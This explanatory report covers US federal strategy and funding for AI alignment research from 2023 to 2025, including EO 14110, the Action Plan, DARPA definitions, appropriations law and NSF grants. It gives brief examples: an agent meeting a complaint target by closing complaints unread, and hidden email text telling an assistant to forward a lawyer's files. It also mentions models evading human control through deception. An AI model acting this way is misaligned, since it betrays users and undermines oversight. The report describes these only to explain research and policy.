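# Alignment Research in US Federal AI Strategy, 2023–2025

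## Three kinds of safety research and how Washington pays for them

Alignment research is technical work on making artificial intelligence (AI) systems do what their developers and users intend, and on detecting when they do not. AI companies do much of this work, and the United States government pays for some of it through grants to universities, contracts with firms and the salaries of its own scientists. President Joe Biden set out a national AI strategy in *Executive Order 14110*, which he signed on October 30, 2023. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and in July his administration published a replacement, *America's AI Action Plan*. Both strategies include safety research, under different names and for different reasons, but only Congress can provide the money for it.

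### Interpretability, control and adversarial robustness

The White House's Action Plan puts the relevant research under one heading, "Invest in AI Interpretability, Control, and Robustness Breakthroughs". The word "alignment" does not appear in it. The clearest official definitions of the three fields are in a 2026 guide from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) for university teams that want to join *AI Forge*, the DARPA research programme the plan called for.

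DARPA defines interpretability as the science of making the behaviour, decisions and impacts of AI systems understandable to people. It is needed because engineers train modern AI models on data instead of writing them line by line, and the result is a mass of numbers that nobody can read as a set of rules. As quoted in Insurance Journal's *‘AI Action Plan’ Does Not Address AGI, Superintelligence, or Alternate Intelligence* (2025), the Action Plan acknowledges that technologists know how language models work "at a high level" but have a poor understanding of what goes on inside the most advanced systems.

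When a bank's model turns down a loan application, the bank can see the input data and the refusal. An interpretability researcher looks for the internal feature that drove the refusal, perhaps one that tracks the applicant's postcode, then switches it off and runs the application again. If the refusal disappears, she has evidence that the feature caused it. DARPA insists on this last step because many current methods show only a correlation between a feature and the output. DARPA also applies the term "interpretability" to methods that study a system's behaviour without access to its internals, so its definition covers more projects than that of a Federation of American Scientists policy memo. The memo, *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, uses the term only for work that examines a model's internals, and borrows a comparison with medical MRI scans.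 It argues for more federal spending on the field, but acknowledges that the field has sceptics and cites an industry estimate that reliable understanding of model internals could take five to ten years.

DARPA uses "control" to mean techniques for building AI systems that "reliably execute human intent". For example, a company might tell an AI agent, a program that takes actions on its own, to reduce the number of open customer complaints. If the agent closes them all unread, it meets the target but not the company's intent. Control research aims to state targets better, detect such behaviour early, and stop or correct the agent. DARPA separates these failures into goal misspecification, where the training objective did not capture what people wanted, and goal misgeneralisation, where the system learned something that worked in training but goes badly wrong in a new situation.

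Adversarial robustness is a system's ability to keep working as intended under deliberate attack. For example, an assistant that summarises a lawyer's email might receive a message with hidden text telling it to forward her files to a stranger. A robust assistant would ignore that instruction and keep summarising. Attackers can also plant corrupted examples in a model's training data. If a camera system fails in fog, that is a reliability problem rather than an adversarial one, because nobody set out to cause the failure.

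The three kinds of research overlap with alignment to different degrees. Control, in DARPA's sense, is nearly a synonym for it. Interpretability serves mainly the second half of the definition, finding out when a system does not do what people intend, though DARPA hopes the same tools might also extract new scientific ideas from models trained on scientific data. Robustness fits least well, because a system can withstand every attack and still pursue a badly chosen goal. But a system that strangers can commandeer is not doing what its users intend. A grant for teaching a chatbot to resist people who try to talk it out of its instructions therefore counts as alignment funding, while a grant for hardening a target-recognition system against camouflage is a doubtful case.

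"Control" also means different things in different documents. In Executive Order 14110, the White House used it for something people have and might lose. The order defines a "dual-use foundation model" as, roughly, a general-purpose model capable enough to threaten national security, and one of the dangers it lists is that the model might allow "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". The phrase describes a hazard rather than a field of research. In the research literature, "control" often means keeping people safe from an AI system even on the assumption that the system is untrustworthy, which is narrower than DARPA's meaning. DARPA includes the narrower idea in a research challenge on confining agents, but an award labeled "control" could equally fund ordinary work on reliability.

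### Testing a system and making it safer

Evaluation means testing what a model can do and how it behaves. It measures problems but does not by itself fix them. This distinction matters for funding because much of what Washington has called AI safety is testing, above all at the US AI Safety Institute (AISI), which the Commerce Department renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025.

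Biden's order leaned the same way. Its first principle was that AI must be safe and secure, which the White House said would take "robust, reliable, repeatable, and standardized evaluations". The same passage mentions the need to cope with AI's "opacity and complexity", the closest the principle comes to interpretability. The instructions that followed mostly called for guidelines, benchmarks, test facilities and procedures for red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. Biden also told the Secretary of Energy to build tools for judging whether models could produce nuclear, chemical or biological threats, and to develop guardrails that reduce those risks. The guardrails are a fix, but most of the surrounding provisions concern measurement or guidance.

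The White House's Action Plan gives testing its own heading, "Build an AI Evaluations Ecosystem", next to the one for research. In practice the two overlap. Designing good tests is itself research, and each of DARPA's three lists of research challenges ends with one on evaluation. Interpretability tools can also serve as tests. The public still gets different things from funding each, because a test report on a particular model goes out of date with that model, while a method for correcting models may carry over to the next.

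### The agencies

Five bodies recur in this history. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, works on measurement and technical standards. It housed AISI and now houses its successor, CAISI. The National Science Foundation (NSF) is an independent agency. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2026 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2025) describes it as a primary source of federal money for university research outside medicine. DARPA pays outside teams to attempt ambitious research for the Defense Department, which its 2026 documents call the Department of War. The Department of Energy runs 17 national laboratories, with computing power and nuclear expertise that few other agencies have. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) advises the president and coordinates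 science policy among the agencies.

Each year Congress divides federal spending among twelve appropriations bills. The commerce, justice and science bill funds NIST, NSF and OSTP, the defence bill funds DARPA, and the energy and water bill funds the Energy Department's research. Each chamber's Appropriations Committee takes up all twelve, but a different subcommittee drafts each one, so no single subcommittee handles all the money for AI safety.

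### From a president's order to a signed grant

A president can order agencies to act by a deadline but cannot give them money to do it. The Constitution forbids anyone to draw money from the Treasury unless Congress has appropriated it by law. In *Congress's Power Over Appropriations*, a legal study for the Congressional Research Service, Stiff (2020) interprets the Supreme Court's cases as barring officials from using their other powers to get around that rule. Biden's Executive Order 14110 therefore ends with a clause making all of it "subject to the availability of appropriations". The order also attaches this condition to individual instructions. For example, it required the Energy Department to draw up a plan for AI testing tools, but to carry it out only as far as the law and available money allowed. An order like this can redirect effort and money that agencies already have, but anything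 more requires Congress to act.

The next step is the budget request. The Federation of American Scientists describes how a research priority could get into one. An interagency council under OSTP names the priority in a national research plan. The White House budget office then tells agencies to align their budgets with the plan, and DARPA, NSF and others write their requests to match. The president sends the combined proposal to Congress, by law on the first Monday in February, though often later. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Federal Budget Process* calls it "only a request to Congress".

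The amount an administration requests can differ greatly from the amount Congress provides. For fiscal year 2026, which began on October 1, 2025, the Trump administration requested $22.7 billion for the science agencies, almost entirely NASA and NSF. That was 33 percent less than the year before. In July 2025, the Senate's appropriations committee proposed a bill that would give them $33.9 billion, almost exactly the previous year's level, according to the Congressional Research Service. Both figures were still only proposals, because a committee's bill does not provide money until both chambers pass it and the president signs it.

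An appropriation is the law that follows. *The Appropriations Process* (Saturno and Lynch, 2023) defines it as a provision that lets an agency enter into financial commitments that the Treasury must then pay. Congress usually appropriates a lump sum for a whole account, so the total shows very little about AI. NIST's main research account received $1.08 billion for fiscal year 2024 and $223 million less the next year, when Congress extended most existing budgets instead of writing new ones. The Congressional Research Service attributes the entire cut to the removal of local projects that members of Congress had inserted the year before.

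The breakdown of the lump sum usually appears in a separate text. Committees write a report on each bill, and an explanatory statement accompanying the final law tells agencies how to split the money. These texts bind an agency only if Congress writes them into the act or the act gives them legal force by referring to them. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, calls this one of the most important principles in the field. GAO's *Principles of Federal Appropriations Law* (2006) describes a 1978 case in which the Agriculture Department was free to finish old conservation projects with money that committee reports had set aside for new ones. Agencies mostly comply anyway, because they must return to the same committees a year later, and Congress may cut the budget of an agency that ignored them or write the instruction into law.

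Last, the agency has to spend the money. It typically publishes a solicitation, or call for proposals, describing the research it wants and the funding it expects to have, then reviews the proposals and signs grants or contracts with the winners. Signing creates an obligation. The payments, called outlays, can stretch over several years, so the amount an agency awards in a year seldom equals the amount it pays out that year.

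### What the wording does to a sum

Suppose Congress gives an agency a $1 billion research account, and the paperwork mentions $10 million for interpretability. On GAO's reading of the law, how much of that $10 million the agency must protect depends on where the amount appears and on its exact wording.

| Where the $10 million appears | Sum the agency cannot divert | Most it may spend on interpretability |
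|---|---|---|
| Only in the president's request | None | Whatever the account allows |
| Only in the explanatory statement | None | Whatever the account allows |
| In the act, as "not to exceed" or "not more than" | None | $10 million |
| In the act, as "not less than" | $10 million | Whatever the account allows |
| In the act, as available "exclusively" | $10 million | $10 million |

"Up to", like "not to exceed", sets a ceiling but does not require an agency to spend anything. In 2002, for example, the head of GAO concluded that a law allowing the State Department to give "not more than" $34 million to the United Nations Population Fund did not require it to give any. An agency that spends less than the ceiling may use the rest for other purposes in the same account. "No less than" sets a minimum, but it is legally binding only in the act itself. In an explanatory statement, it carries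 only political weight, and press releases that quote the phrase rarely identify which kind of text it comes from.

### Counting the money

A dollar figure for AI safety can therefore mean different things, so each figure below has one of four labels. "Requested" means that the president or an agency has asked Congress for the money. "Appropriated" means that Congress has provided it in law; cases where only an explanatory statement names the purpose are identified in the text. "Awarded" means that an agency has committed the money to a recipient. "Taken from existing budgets" means that an agency pays for the work out of a general account, with no new money for the purpose. Agencies carry out many of the instructions in an executive order this way.

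Amounts under these labels cannot be added into a total, because the same $10 million can be requested in February, appropriated the next winter and awarded the year after that, and would be counted three times. Money in a solicitation is not listed as "awarded" until the agency has chosen recipients, since agencies sometimes award less than they advertise. Money is "attached" to a purpose when an appropriation, solicitation or award designates it for that purpose. NIST's $1.08 billion was not attached to AI safety, although the institute's AI work drew on the same account.

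## Executive Order 14110, October 2023

Executive Order 14110 is 110 pages long, the longest executive order in history according to *One year later, how has the White House AI Executive Order delivered on its promises?* (Kerry, 2024). Its only dollar figure is $2 million. Biden told the Small Business Administration to prioritize spending "up to" that amount, from an existing prize fund, on business accelerators that teach small firms about AI. The order provided no money for safety research.

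In several places, Executive Order 14110 directed money that agencies already had. Whether it was a safety-research programme depends on which research it named.

### What the order names

Executive Order 14110 does not use the noun "alignment" or any form of the words "interpretability" or "explainability". It applies the verb "align" to AI systems only in a passage on schools, where they should "align with privacy-related laws and regulations". "Robust" occurs twice and describes evaluations both times. "Control" occurs in the phrase "human control" in the definition of a dual-use foundation model, and elsewhere refers to things like access to databases of dangerous genetic sequences or large companies' hold over key inputs.

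The order's first principle, in section 2(a), includes some of the ideas behind the missing words. It says AI systems should "function as intended" and be "resilient against misuse or dangerous modifications", which comes close to the definitions of alignment and adversarial robustness. But the order relies on "testing and evaluations", including monitoring after release, to achieve both aims. The same paragraph calls on agencies to deal with security risks "while navigating" AI's "opacity and complexity". Navigating opacity means working around it, whereas interpretability researchers try to reduce it. The order's later instructions do not address opacity.

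Two provisions come close to calling for interpretability research. In section 7.2, Biden told the Secretary of Agriculture to write guidance for state and local offices that use automated systems to run public benefits. The systems should allow auditors to examine "the logic used to arrive at an individual decision", so that a family refused food aid can appeal. This is easy when the system is a list of eligibility rules but much harder when it is a large neural network, and Biden did not ask anyone to do the interpretability research needed to audit one. In section 8, he encouraged independent regulators to clarify what they expect of firms' "ability to explain their use of AI models", but a bank can explain why it uses a model without knowing how the model works.

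The order mentions AI safety research by name only once, in section 4.6, which covers models whose weights (the numbers that determine a model's outputs) are open to the public. Biden gave the Commerce Department 270 days to consult the public about these models and report back. One topic for the consultation was their benefit to research, "including research into AI safety and risk management". Open weights can help this research because scientists need a model's weights to study its internal workings. The section did not fund any research.

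In section 9, Biden told NSF to fund a research network on privacy-enhancing technologies within 120 days, working with the Energy Department. These technologies let analysts learn from data without exposing the people in it. He also told NSF to give priority, where feasible, to research that would help agencies adopt them. The order thus directs funding to a named field of technical research on reducing AI's risks, but it does not do so for interpretability, control or adversarial robustness.

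### From dangerous models to tests

The strongest evidence for reading the order as a response to alignment problems is its definition of a "dual-use foundation model". The definition covers general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that are dangerous or could easily be modified to become dangerous. Safeguards do not exempt a model, so a chatbot that refuses to discuss nerve agents still counts if it could help someone make them once the refusals are removed.

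The White House gave three examples of danger: models that make it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, models that find and exploit software flaws automatically, and models that permit the evasion of human control. The last is a central concern of alignment research, although the order's wording leaves open whether the model itself or a person using it would evade control.

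The instructions that follow address some of these dangers in more detail than others. Biological weapons take up most of section 4.4, which called for an assessment by the Department of Homeland Security, a study by the National Academies, and a framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA. For cyberattacks, Biden ordered the Defense and Homeland Security departments to run pilot projects that use AI to find and fix flaws in government software. Evasion of human control has no section of its own. The closest provision is a clause in the reporting requirement covering any tests a company has run on a model's capacity for "self-replication or propagation".

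The order's general response to all of these risks was testing. Its definition of red-teaming covers the search for harmful or discriminatory outputs and "unforeseen or undesirable system behaviors", which would include a model deceiving its operators. Fixing such flaws is outside the red team's job.

Section 4.1 gave most of the testing work to NIST, with a deadline of 270 days, or July 26, 2024. NIST had to write companions for generative AI to its existing AI risk framework and its framework for secure software. It also had to start an initiative on benchmarks for harmful capabilities, particularly in cybersecurity and biosecurity, and write red-teaming procedures for developers. With the Energy Department and NSF, it had to help make testbeds available, which are facilities for rigorous, repeatable tests. Congress had not funded these tasks, so NIST had to pay for them from existing budgets.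 The order does not mention the US AI Safety Institute (AISI), which later did much of this work and which Vice President Kamala Harris announced at the time of Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023.

The Energy Department's assignment, also due in 270 days, came closest to technical safety research. The department's tools had to assess "near-term extrapolations" of what AI systems could do, and designing tests for models that do not exist yet is a research problem. But Biden told the department to use "existing solutions where possible", and the guardrails he ordered were for outside threats, from nuclear weapons to attacks on the power grid. Such guardrails can stop a model from answering a terrorist's question, but they do not make it better at pursuing its operator's goals.

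### What companies had to report

Section 4.2 was the part of the order that bound private companies most directly. Biden gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require reports from any company developing, or showing an intention to develop, a potential dual-use foundation model. The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence. Companies had to describe their current and planned training runs, say who held the model's weights, and explain how they protected both from theft or sabotage. They also had to hand over the results of red-team tests and describe any steps they had taken in response.

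Anyone with a very large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power. The order also gave the Commerce Department 90 days to propose regulations requiring cloud companies to report foreign customers who used their machines to train large models that could aid cyberattacks.

Until Commerce set its own thresholds, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or more than 10²³ if it was trained mainly on biological sequences. It also applied to computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second and fast enough links between their machines. A cluster at that threshold would need about eleven and a half days to perform 10²⁶ operations at its theoretical maximum speed, and longer in practice because no cluster sustains that speed.

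Although the reporting duty was broad, it gave Commerce no power to stop a training run or delay a release, and it did not clearly oblige companies to test anything. Before NIST published its guidance, a company had to disclose the results of "any red-team testing that the company has conducted" on a short list of dangers, so a company that had run no such tests had no results to disclose. Section 4.2 touched on research in one place, where it asked companies to report "mitigations to improve performance on these red-team tests". Knowing that the government would read about these mitigations gave companies some reason to develop them at their own expense.

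Commerce met the 90-day deadline, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024). In September 2024, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), that would write the reporting duty into federal regulations. Companies would report every quarter and answer the bureau's follow-up questions, according to the law firm Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*. The rule was still a proposal in October 2024.

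### The research provisions of section 5.2

Most of the research money the order could influence was at NSF, and in section 5.2 Biden told the agency what to do with it. The section's stated aims include "risk-mitigation methods for AI" and the promotion of "safe, responsible, fair, privacy-protecting, and trustworthy AI systems", but the tasks themselves are more general.

The order gave NSF 90 days to launch a pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers computing power, data and models that they could not otherwise afford. It describes the pilot's purpose as "AI-related research and development", without mentioning safety. NSF also had to fund at least one regional innovation centre focused on AI within 150 days, and set up at least four new National AI Research Institutes within 540 days, in addition to the 25 it already funded. The order did not assign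 the new institutes a subject.

The order gave the Energy Department 120 days to start a pilot expanding its training programmes for scientists, with the goal of training 500 new researchers by 2025 to meet "the rising demand for AI talent". The department could use only available appropriations. Graduates might go on to study deception in language models or work in other fields, such as climate modelling.

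Agencies could choose to use these general instruments for safety, and they did so with the NAIRR pilot. Its first call for proposals gave preference to projects on "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI". Suitable research aims included increasing the interpretability of models, making them less vulnerable to adversarial attacks, and assuring that a model's behaviour "aligns with societal values and obeys safety guarantees". This is a fair description of alignment research, and it comes from the agencies that ran the call, not from the order. The San Diego Supercomputer Center (SDSC, 2024) reported that NSF and the Energy Department issued the call together and would take proposals until March 1, 2024.

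Successful applicants received access to computing resources. Computing time matters a great deal to academics who want to study large models, but it does not pay doctoral students' salaries. The preference for safety applied to one call. A later call, described in the University of Rhode Island's *NAIRR Pilot Resource Requests to Advance AI Research*, was open to projects in any of the pilot's focus areas, such as AI methods for scientific discovery and open-source models for specific applications.

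### What agencies had finished by late 2024

The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (July 2024) reported that agencies had completed every task due within 270 days on schedule. *Key AI Accomplishments in the Year Since the Biden-Harris Administration's Landmark Executive Order* (2024), also from the White House, made the same claim for the whole first year, which covered more than a hundred tasks. Both reports were the administration's assessments of its own work. A task such as "establish guidelines" is also complete once the guidelines exist, whether or not anyone follows them.

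| Task | Agency | Type | Deadline | Source of money | Position in late October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidelines and benchmarks (4.1) | NIST | Testing | 270 days | Existing budgets | NIST and AISI had published risk frameworks |
| Evaluation tools, testbeds and guardrails (4.1) | Energy | Testing, some research | 270 days | Existing budgets | Tools and testbeds in use for nuclear risks |
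| Reports on large models and clusters (4.2) | Commerce | Reporting | 90 days | None named | Companies had reported; quarterly rule proposed |
| Research-resource pilot (5.2) | NSF | Research | 90 days | Existing budgets and donated resources | More than 150 teams had access |
| Four new AI institutes (5.2) | NSF | Research | 540 days | Existing budgets | Two open |
| Training for 500 researchers (5.2) | Energy | Training | 120 days to launch | Existing budgets | Training under way |
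| National security memorandum (4.8) | White House staff | Policy | 270 days for a proposal | None named | Biden had issued it |

The record is strongest on testing and reporting. According to the White House's one-year account, companies had notified Commerce of their red-team results, training plans and large clusters. AISI had begun testing new models before release under agreements with two leading developers, and the Energy Department had used its tools to assess whether models posed a nuclear risk. The entry on the department's testing work doesn't mention guardrails, which Biden had also ordered.

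Both new NSF institutes were for astronomy, and the remaining two were not due until April 2025. The NAIRR teams worked in 34 states on subjects including AI safety, deepfake detection, medical diagnosis and materials engineering, but the White House did not say how many worked on safety. As part of its response to the order, NSF also presented a new test-bed initiative to help researchers "develop, test and refine responsible AI systems in real-world settings".

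The one-year account also lists research funding, including a competition worth up to $100 million for AI-assisted work on semiconductor materials, $68 million from the Energy Department for AI in science, and $23 million from NSF for privacy-preserving data sharing. Another $18 million, which NSF announced with philanthropic partners, went to 44 teams working on the responsible design of technology, including its ethical and legal aspects. None of this funding was designated for interpretability, control or adversarial robustness. It came from existing agency funds or outside partners rather than new appropriations under the order. NSF had separate safety grants, some of which predated the order.

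### Research programme or testing regime?

The order was partly a research programme, because nobody had reliable tests for dangerous capabilities in 2023 and developing them was itself science. Benchmarks for biosecurity and tools that anticipate future models require new methods, and a government that cannot measure a hazard will struggle to choose research that reduces it. But after NIST has written a good benchmark for deception, someone still has to work out how to train a model that does not deceive, and Biden did not assign that work to any agency.

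Biden told NSF to fund a privacy network, a regional innovation centre and four institutes from its existing budget, but he did not tell it to fund any interpretability projects. The order's lack of dollar figures is excusable because Congress controls appropriations, but that doesn't explain this omission. He could have given the four institutes a safety theme at no extra cost.

The best counterevidence is the first NAIRR call, in which officials who shared the order's aims turned a general instruction into support for alignment research within months. Giving agencies capacity and letting them choose the topics can work well in a young field, where the president's staff may not know which methods are promising. But it is a weak commitment, because the next call can have different priorities without anyone amending the order.

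Outside assessments at the one-year mark focused mostly on rules and paperwork. Kerry thought the most consequential product was perhaps the White House budget office's guidance on how agencies should manage their own use of AI. In Axios' *AI executive order hits 1-year mark* (2024), an outside group described agencies as hard at work on "guidelines, memos, and reports". In both its text and its results, the order was mainly a testing and reporting regime, with some general research capacity that agencies could use for safety and sometimes did.

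### The National Security Memorandum of October 2024

In section 4.8 of the order, Biden asked his national security adviser and a deputy chief of staff to propose a memorandum on military and intelligence uses of AI within 270 days. The instruction covered risk management and the threat from adversaries' AI but did not mention safety research. The White House's resulting *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), dated October 24, 2024, goes further than the order by explicitly including research on AI safety.

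Section 3.3(h) of the memorandum told eight bodies to "prioritize research on AI safety and trustworthiness". They were the Defense, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security departments, NSF, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. The work "may include research on interpretability", formal methods (mathematical proofs that software meets a specification), privacy technologies and several other fields. A companion paragraph told the same eight to prioritise research on the "security, robustness, and reliability of AI systems and controls". The memorandum's definition of AI safety covers harm from the "unintended behavior of AI models", so it includes alignment.

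The memorandum included these words, which were missing from the order, but they created little obligation. Interpretability was an example of what agencies might study, and they could leave it out. Both instructions applied only "as appropriate" and specified no deadline or funding. The memorandum ends with the same appropriations clause as the order. An agency could comply by giving a safety project higher priority, or by concluding that its existing research already met the instruction.

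The testing instructions in the same section are far more specific. Within 180 days, AISI had to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their release. The tests would cover the models' ability to help with cyberattacks and with biological or chemical weapons, to "autonomously carry out malicious behavior", and to automate the development of other models that could do these things. AISI also had 180 days to publish guidance on measuring dangerous capabilities and checking whether safeguards work. The NSA had 120 days to build a capacity for classified cyber testing. The Energy Department had 120 days to seek a testing capacity for nuclear and radiological risks, and 180 days to finish its first evaluation of a frontier model. The department's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024) describes it as leading work to "help understand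 and mitigate" risks.

The memorandum also described AI as a contest more openly than the order did. The order called for American leadership but measured it partly by the safeguards the country built and shared, and it promised to promote safety principles with other nations, "including our competitors". In the memorandum, the White House kept the commitment to international safety norms but warned that the United States "risks losing ground to strategic competitors", who were "working hard to catch up". The memorandum, a document about national security competition, was the first presidential instruction on AI safety research to name interpretability, nine months before Trump's Action Plan.

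The memorandum required the main national security departments to report to the president within 270 days, and then every year for at least five years, on how they had carried out all their tasks under it, including any research. Of the eight bodies with research instructions, this covered Defense, Commerce, Energy and the three intelligence bodies, but not Homeland Security or NSF. The first reports were due in July 2025. Even the earliest testing deadline in section 3.3, at 120 days, fell in February 2025, a month after Biden left office.

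## National Science Foundation grants for AI safety

NSF funded research close to alignment before Biden signed Executive Order 14110 and continued to do so after Trump revoked the order. Its main commitments were a program of university grants for safe machine learning, a computing platform for studying how large language models work internally, and an institute for trustworthy AI.

### Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

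NSF opened the grant programme in February 2023. Its call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), offered $20 million, half in fiscal year 2023 and half in 2024. A "learning-enabled system" is any system with a machine-learning component, such as a self-driving car or a medical chatbot.

The programme's two private partners were Open Philanthropy, which recommends charitable grants, and the Good Ventures foundation. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF for the programme, as part of its work on "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence". The $20 million probably includes that grant, which would put the federal share at about $15 million. The partners could observe the review process and read the grantees' annual reports, but NSF chose the winners.

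Applicants could request up to $800,000 over three years or up to $1.5 million over four. NSF expected to make about nine awards a year. Five grants of $800,000 and four of $1.5 million would total $10 million.

The call set strict requirements for evidence of safety. For example, a team building a delivery robot that recognises pedestrians with a neural network would have had to explain in plain English what safety means for the whole robot, such as never coming within a metre of a person, and define it precisely enough to prove or measure. The team would also have had to list the conditions under which the robot would meet that definition, such as daylight and dry pavements. It would have needed a method for checking how far the robot meets the definition, and a plan to validate that method through simulations and prototypes. Teams asking for the larger grants had to run experiments on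 an actual system, or NSF would return their proposals without review.

NSF also ruled out projects that would make a system safer only as a side effect of making it more accurate. Without this rule, researchers could have presented almost any machine-learning project as safety research.

The programme partly matched the three fields that the Action Plan later named. Interpretability was eligible, because NSF wrote that safety may sometimes require new methods for "reverse-engineering, inspecting, and interpreting the internal logic of learned models". Much of what DARPA calls control was also eligible, because NSF's list of undesirable behaviours included "competently achieving unintended objectives", a good description of misalignment. However, NSF excluded research on securing systems against adversaries, which ruled out most work on adversarial robustness.

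NSF (2023) announced the first awards, $10.9 million for 11 projects, on October 31, 2023, the day after Biden signed his executive order on AI. NSF said a Harvard project would develop mathematical assurances that generative AI systems "will not stray from their intended behavior", with checks and fail-safes for technologies like ChatGPT. University of Virginia researchers would generate rare but realistic driving scenarios that cause autonomous vehicles to fail, then improve the software so that the failures do not recur. A joint project of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) and the University of Illinois would develop algorithms to assess the safety of AI systems that generate sequences, and try to align those systems with human values.

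NSF described only two of the 11 projects, Harvard's and UCLA's, as being about generative AI. Most of the others dealt with robots, vehicles, power grids or reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. For example, the University of Nebraska and Augusta University planned to test their methods on F1Tenth cars, which Augusta University's *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems* describes as a small-scale system of real autonomous vehicles. None of NSF's 11 summaries mentions interpretability.

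The first round of grants funded a good deal of safety research but only a little that applies directly to language models, largely because of who applied and won. Alur, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025) write in *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* that most of the grantees came from control theory, formal methods or the study of physical machinery run by computers. Control theory, a much older field than AI control, is the mathematics of steering machines, such as keeping an aircraft level. These researchers are good at proving that a machine will stay within a safe zone. A drone's safe zone is a region of space, but nobody can yet define the boundary between a misleading answer and an honest one in the same way. Alur and colleagues acknowledge that formal verification scales badly and often cannot handle properties that depend on meaning.

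NSF had a second deadline in January 2024, and at least one of the resulting awards was closer to alignment. Adams (2024), in *Improving the safety of LLM foundation models*, reports that Han Zhao and Tong Zhang of the University of Illinois won $800,000. They planned to develop safety measures that a computer can calculate from a model's output, because human labelling is slow and labellers disagree. They would then use these to detect unsafe behaviour and retrain open models to reduce it. One of the project's three parts, "Alignment Safety", aims to match a model's responses to what its users want. Another 2024 award, to Kyriakos Vamvoudakis at Georgia Tech, was more typical of the programme. According to CPS-VO's *Improving Safety by Synthesizing Interacting Model-based and Model-free Learning Approaches*, the project uses control theory and formal methods and runs until September 2027.

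The call had no third deadline, and NSF has since archived it. On February 26, 2025, five weeks after Trump took office, grantees met other safety researchers at the University of Pennsylvania. In their report on the meeting, Alur and colleagues argue for more federal money. They say companies give safety less priority because it is hard to earn money from, so government should pay academics to do it. AI companies do pay for a good deal of alignment research, so the argument is stronger for work that no single firm would profit from. Examples on the workshop's agenda include benchmarks for different settings, methods of certifying systems, and research on whether interpretability can help defend language models against attacks.

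Since the programme ended, researchers have had to seek safety funding through NSF's general competitions, and some have received it. AI Analytics' *Controlling Generative Models* lists an award to Kilian Weinberger at Cornell University for research on making generative models controllable enough to use in healthcare and education. The award abstract promises to advance "the field of artificial intelligence safety", and the award number indicates that Cornell applied in fiscal year 2025. Grant Engine, a commercial database of funding opportunities, lists another award for a public collection of attacks, defences and evaluation tools for language models. General programmes can support this kind of work, but they do not require applicants to define safety and prove that they have improved it.

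### The National Deep Inference Fabric

NSF's largest identifiable award for interpretability in this period went to Northeastern University in Boston, for a project led by computer scientist David Bau. NSF put the project's value at $9 million. Northeastern Global News reported the award in May 2024 in *NSF funds groundbreaking research project led by Northeastern to ‘democratize’ artificial intelligence*.

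"Inference" means running a trained model to get an answer. Companies that sell access to a chatbot normally return only the answer, but interpretability researchers need to see and change the millions of intermediate values the model computes along the way. They could do this by running an open model on their own hardware, but the largest models often have more than 100 billion parameters. At two bytes each, the parameters alone take up more than 200 gigabytes of memory. Few university departments can afford machines of that size for one experiment.

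The project runs the models in one place so that researchers can share them. The award's description, reproduced in HigherGov's *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models*, has three parts: a computing service that hosts the largest open models, a free software library, and a national training programme. The hardware comes from DeltaAI, an NSF-funded computing cluster at the University of Illinois.

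To test the postcode example, a researcher would use the library to write a short program on her own computer, specifying which internal values to record and which to alter while the model reads a loan application. She sends the program to the service, which runs it inside the large model and returns the recorded values and the new answer. If switching off the suspected postcode feature changes the decision, she has the causal evidence that DARPA asks for. Other scientists can repeat the experiment exactly because they have access to the model and the code. Many people can use the same copy of the model at once, which lowers the cost of each experiment.

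NSF announced $9 million for the project and is paying it in instalments. It committed $1.6 million at first and had awarded a total of $6.2 million by August 2025, according to HigherGov. The agreement runs until April 2028.

The award description covers only the access that Bau's team planned to provide, so it is not evidence of any discoveries that resulted. The service can host only models whose developers have published the weights, so academics cannot use it to examine the closed models that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic sell. If the most capable models stay closed, researchers will have to hope that what they learn from open models also applies to closed ones.

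### TRAILS

The largest single award, $20 million from NSF and NIST, went to the Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law & Society (TRAILS), which NSF announced in May 2023 as one of its National AI Research Institutes. The University of Maryland leads the institute, and its partners are George Washington University, Morgan State University and Cornell.

TRAILS was still distributing money in 2026. Ventsias (2026) reported in August that the institute had chosen five projects for its fourth round of seed grants, which help new teams produce early results so they can apply for larger grants elsewhere. The five grants range from $40,000 to $160,000 and total just over $515,000.

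Only one of the five projects is mainly about making an AI system behave better. Nan Wu and Peng Wei of George Washington University will try to make vision-language models, which process images and text together, more reliable at guiding drones over cities. They plan to test the models in simulations with changing light and unexpected obstacles. The other four cover public reactions to AI failures, a certificate in responsible AI for public health students, the language people use to express trust in AI, and how local governments apply AI principles. These are reasonable subjects for an institute on law and society, but they're not alignment research. Treating the whole $20 million as alignment funding would roughly double the apparent federal effort.

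### What the awards owe to Executive Order 14110

Most of this funding did not result from the executive order. Both rounds of Safe Learning-Enabled Systems grants came from a solicitation that NSF published eight months before the order, and TRAILS was already running. The National Deep Inference Fabric came six months after the order, which did not call for it. Eleni Miltsakaki, NSF's programme director for the project, said only that it "aligns with the goals" of the order.

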